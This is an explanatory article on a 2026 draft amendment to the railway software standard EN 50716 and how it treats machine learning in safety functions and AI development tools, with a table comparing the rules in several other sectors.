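A draft amendment from April 2026 to EN 50716, the standard for railway software, includes the problem of decomposability. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces much of the draft. According to the draft, engineers using machine learning do not trace system requirements down to components, and the training data probably don't represent every possible input, so it is hard to show how much the tests cover.

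The draft names four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving, either with existing techniques or with those under development:

- making sure that the training data are complete and accurate enough
- verifying a trained model whose structure nobody can analyse
- confirming that the model has learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks, and with models that rely on correlations instead of causes

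This is very close to the definition of class III in TR 5469. The draft doesn't forbid machine learning in a safety function. If a function needs a SIL, engineers must develop the model's program code and the training algorithm to the relevant requirements of the standard, and add measures that assure the learning process and its result, but the draft doesn't specify measures that would be sufficient. The committee also kept the existing recommendations and considered it too early to relax the provisions for safety functions. For software at Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1, the standard neither recommends nor discourages AI.

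The lack of a method matters because a guardrail is harder to build for a train than for a slow robot. A train that travels at 100 km/h and brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop. Conventional train protection can enforce signals and speed limits, but it doesn't detect a car stuck on a level crossing. If only a learned camera system can recognise the car from that distance, it has to perform the safety function alone. A railway could still use the system as an extra aid for the driver, provided the safety argument doesn't rely on it.

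Most of the new guidance covers AI tools for developers. Engineers might use a language model to write code from a specification, derive test cases from requirements or compare test results with expectations. Under the draft, the restrictive table of techniques applies to software that runs on the railway and not directly to such tools.

A tool can introduce or miss errors too. If a cloud service generates the tests for a braking program and the supplier replaces the underlying model a month later, the engineers may be unable to reproduce the tests for an accident investigator. The draft therefore advises them to record model and data versions and to keep local copies if possible. Trains remain in service for decades, and few language model suppliers are likely to keep an old version available that long.

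The comment period for the amendment ended on 26 June 2026, and publication is due in April 2027. The amendment adds no technical requirements, so it will not give railway companies a new way to certify a learned safety function.

### How the sectors compare

| Sector | May a learned component carry a safety function? | At what level? | With what evidence? | Are foundation models addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
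| Road vehicles | Yes, if the authority accepts the safety case for the complete vehicle | Up to ASIL D in principle, but the ISO 26262 software methods do not work for the weights | Safety case, audits, driving tests and monitoring | Not separately; Japan has asked the UN group to examine end-to-end systems |
| Machinery in the EU | Yes, with a notified body if its behaviour is "self-evolving" | The risk assessment determines the level | Risk assessment and technical file; by August 2028 also data governance and logging for high-risk AI | Not separately; undocumented pretraining data will be a problem |
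| Industrial robots | Possible, but ISO 10218 gives no method for assuring the model | The same level as a conventional safety function | Tests of stops and limits, and an assessment of each application | No |
| Humanoids | Unsettled; a learned balance controller may have to carry one | Unsettled while ISO 25785-1 is a draft | Proof that the robot can reach a stable position, or that nobody is within falling distance | No established route |
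| Aircraft | Possible for a frozen model, subject to the authority's approval | Depends on how serious a failure would be | Learning assurance and an operational design domain for the model | No established route; pretraining data are the main obstacle |
| Railways | Not forbidden, but EN 50716 offers no sufficient method | AI is a neutral choice only at Basic Integrity | Conventional methods for the code, plus measures that nobody has yet defined for the trained model | As development tools, but not as controllers |
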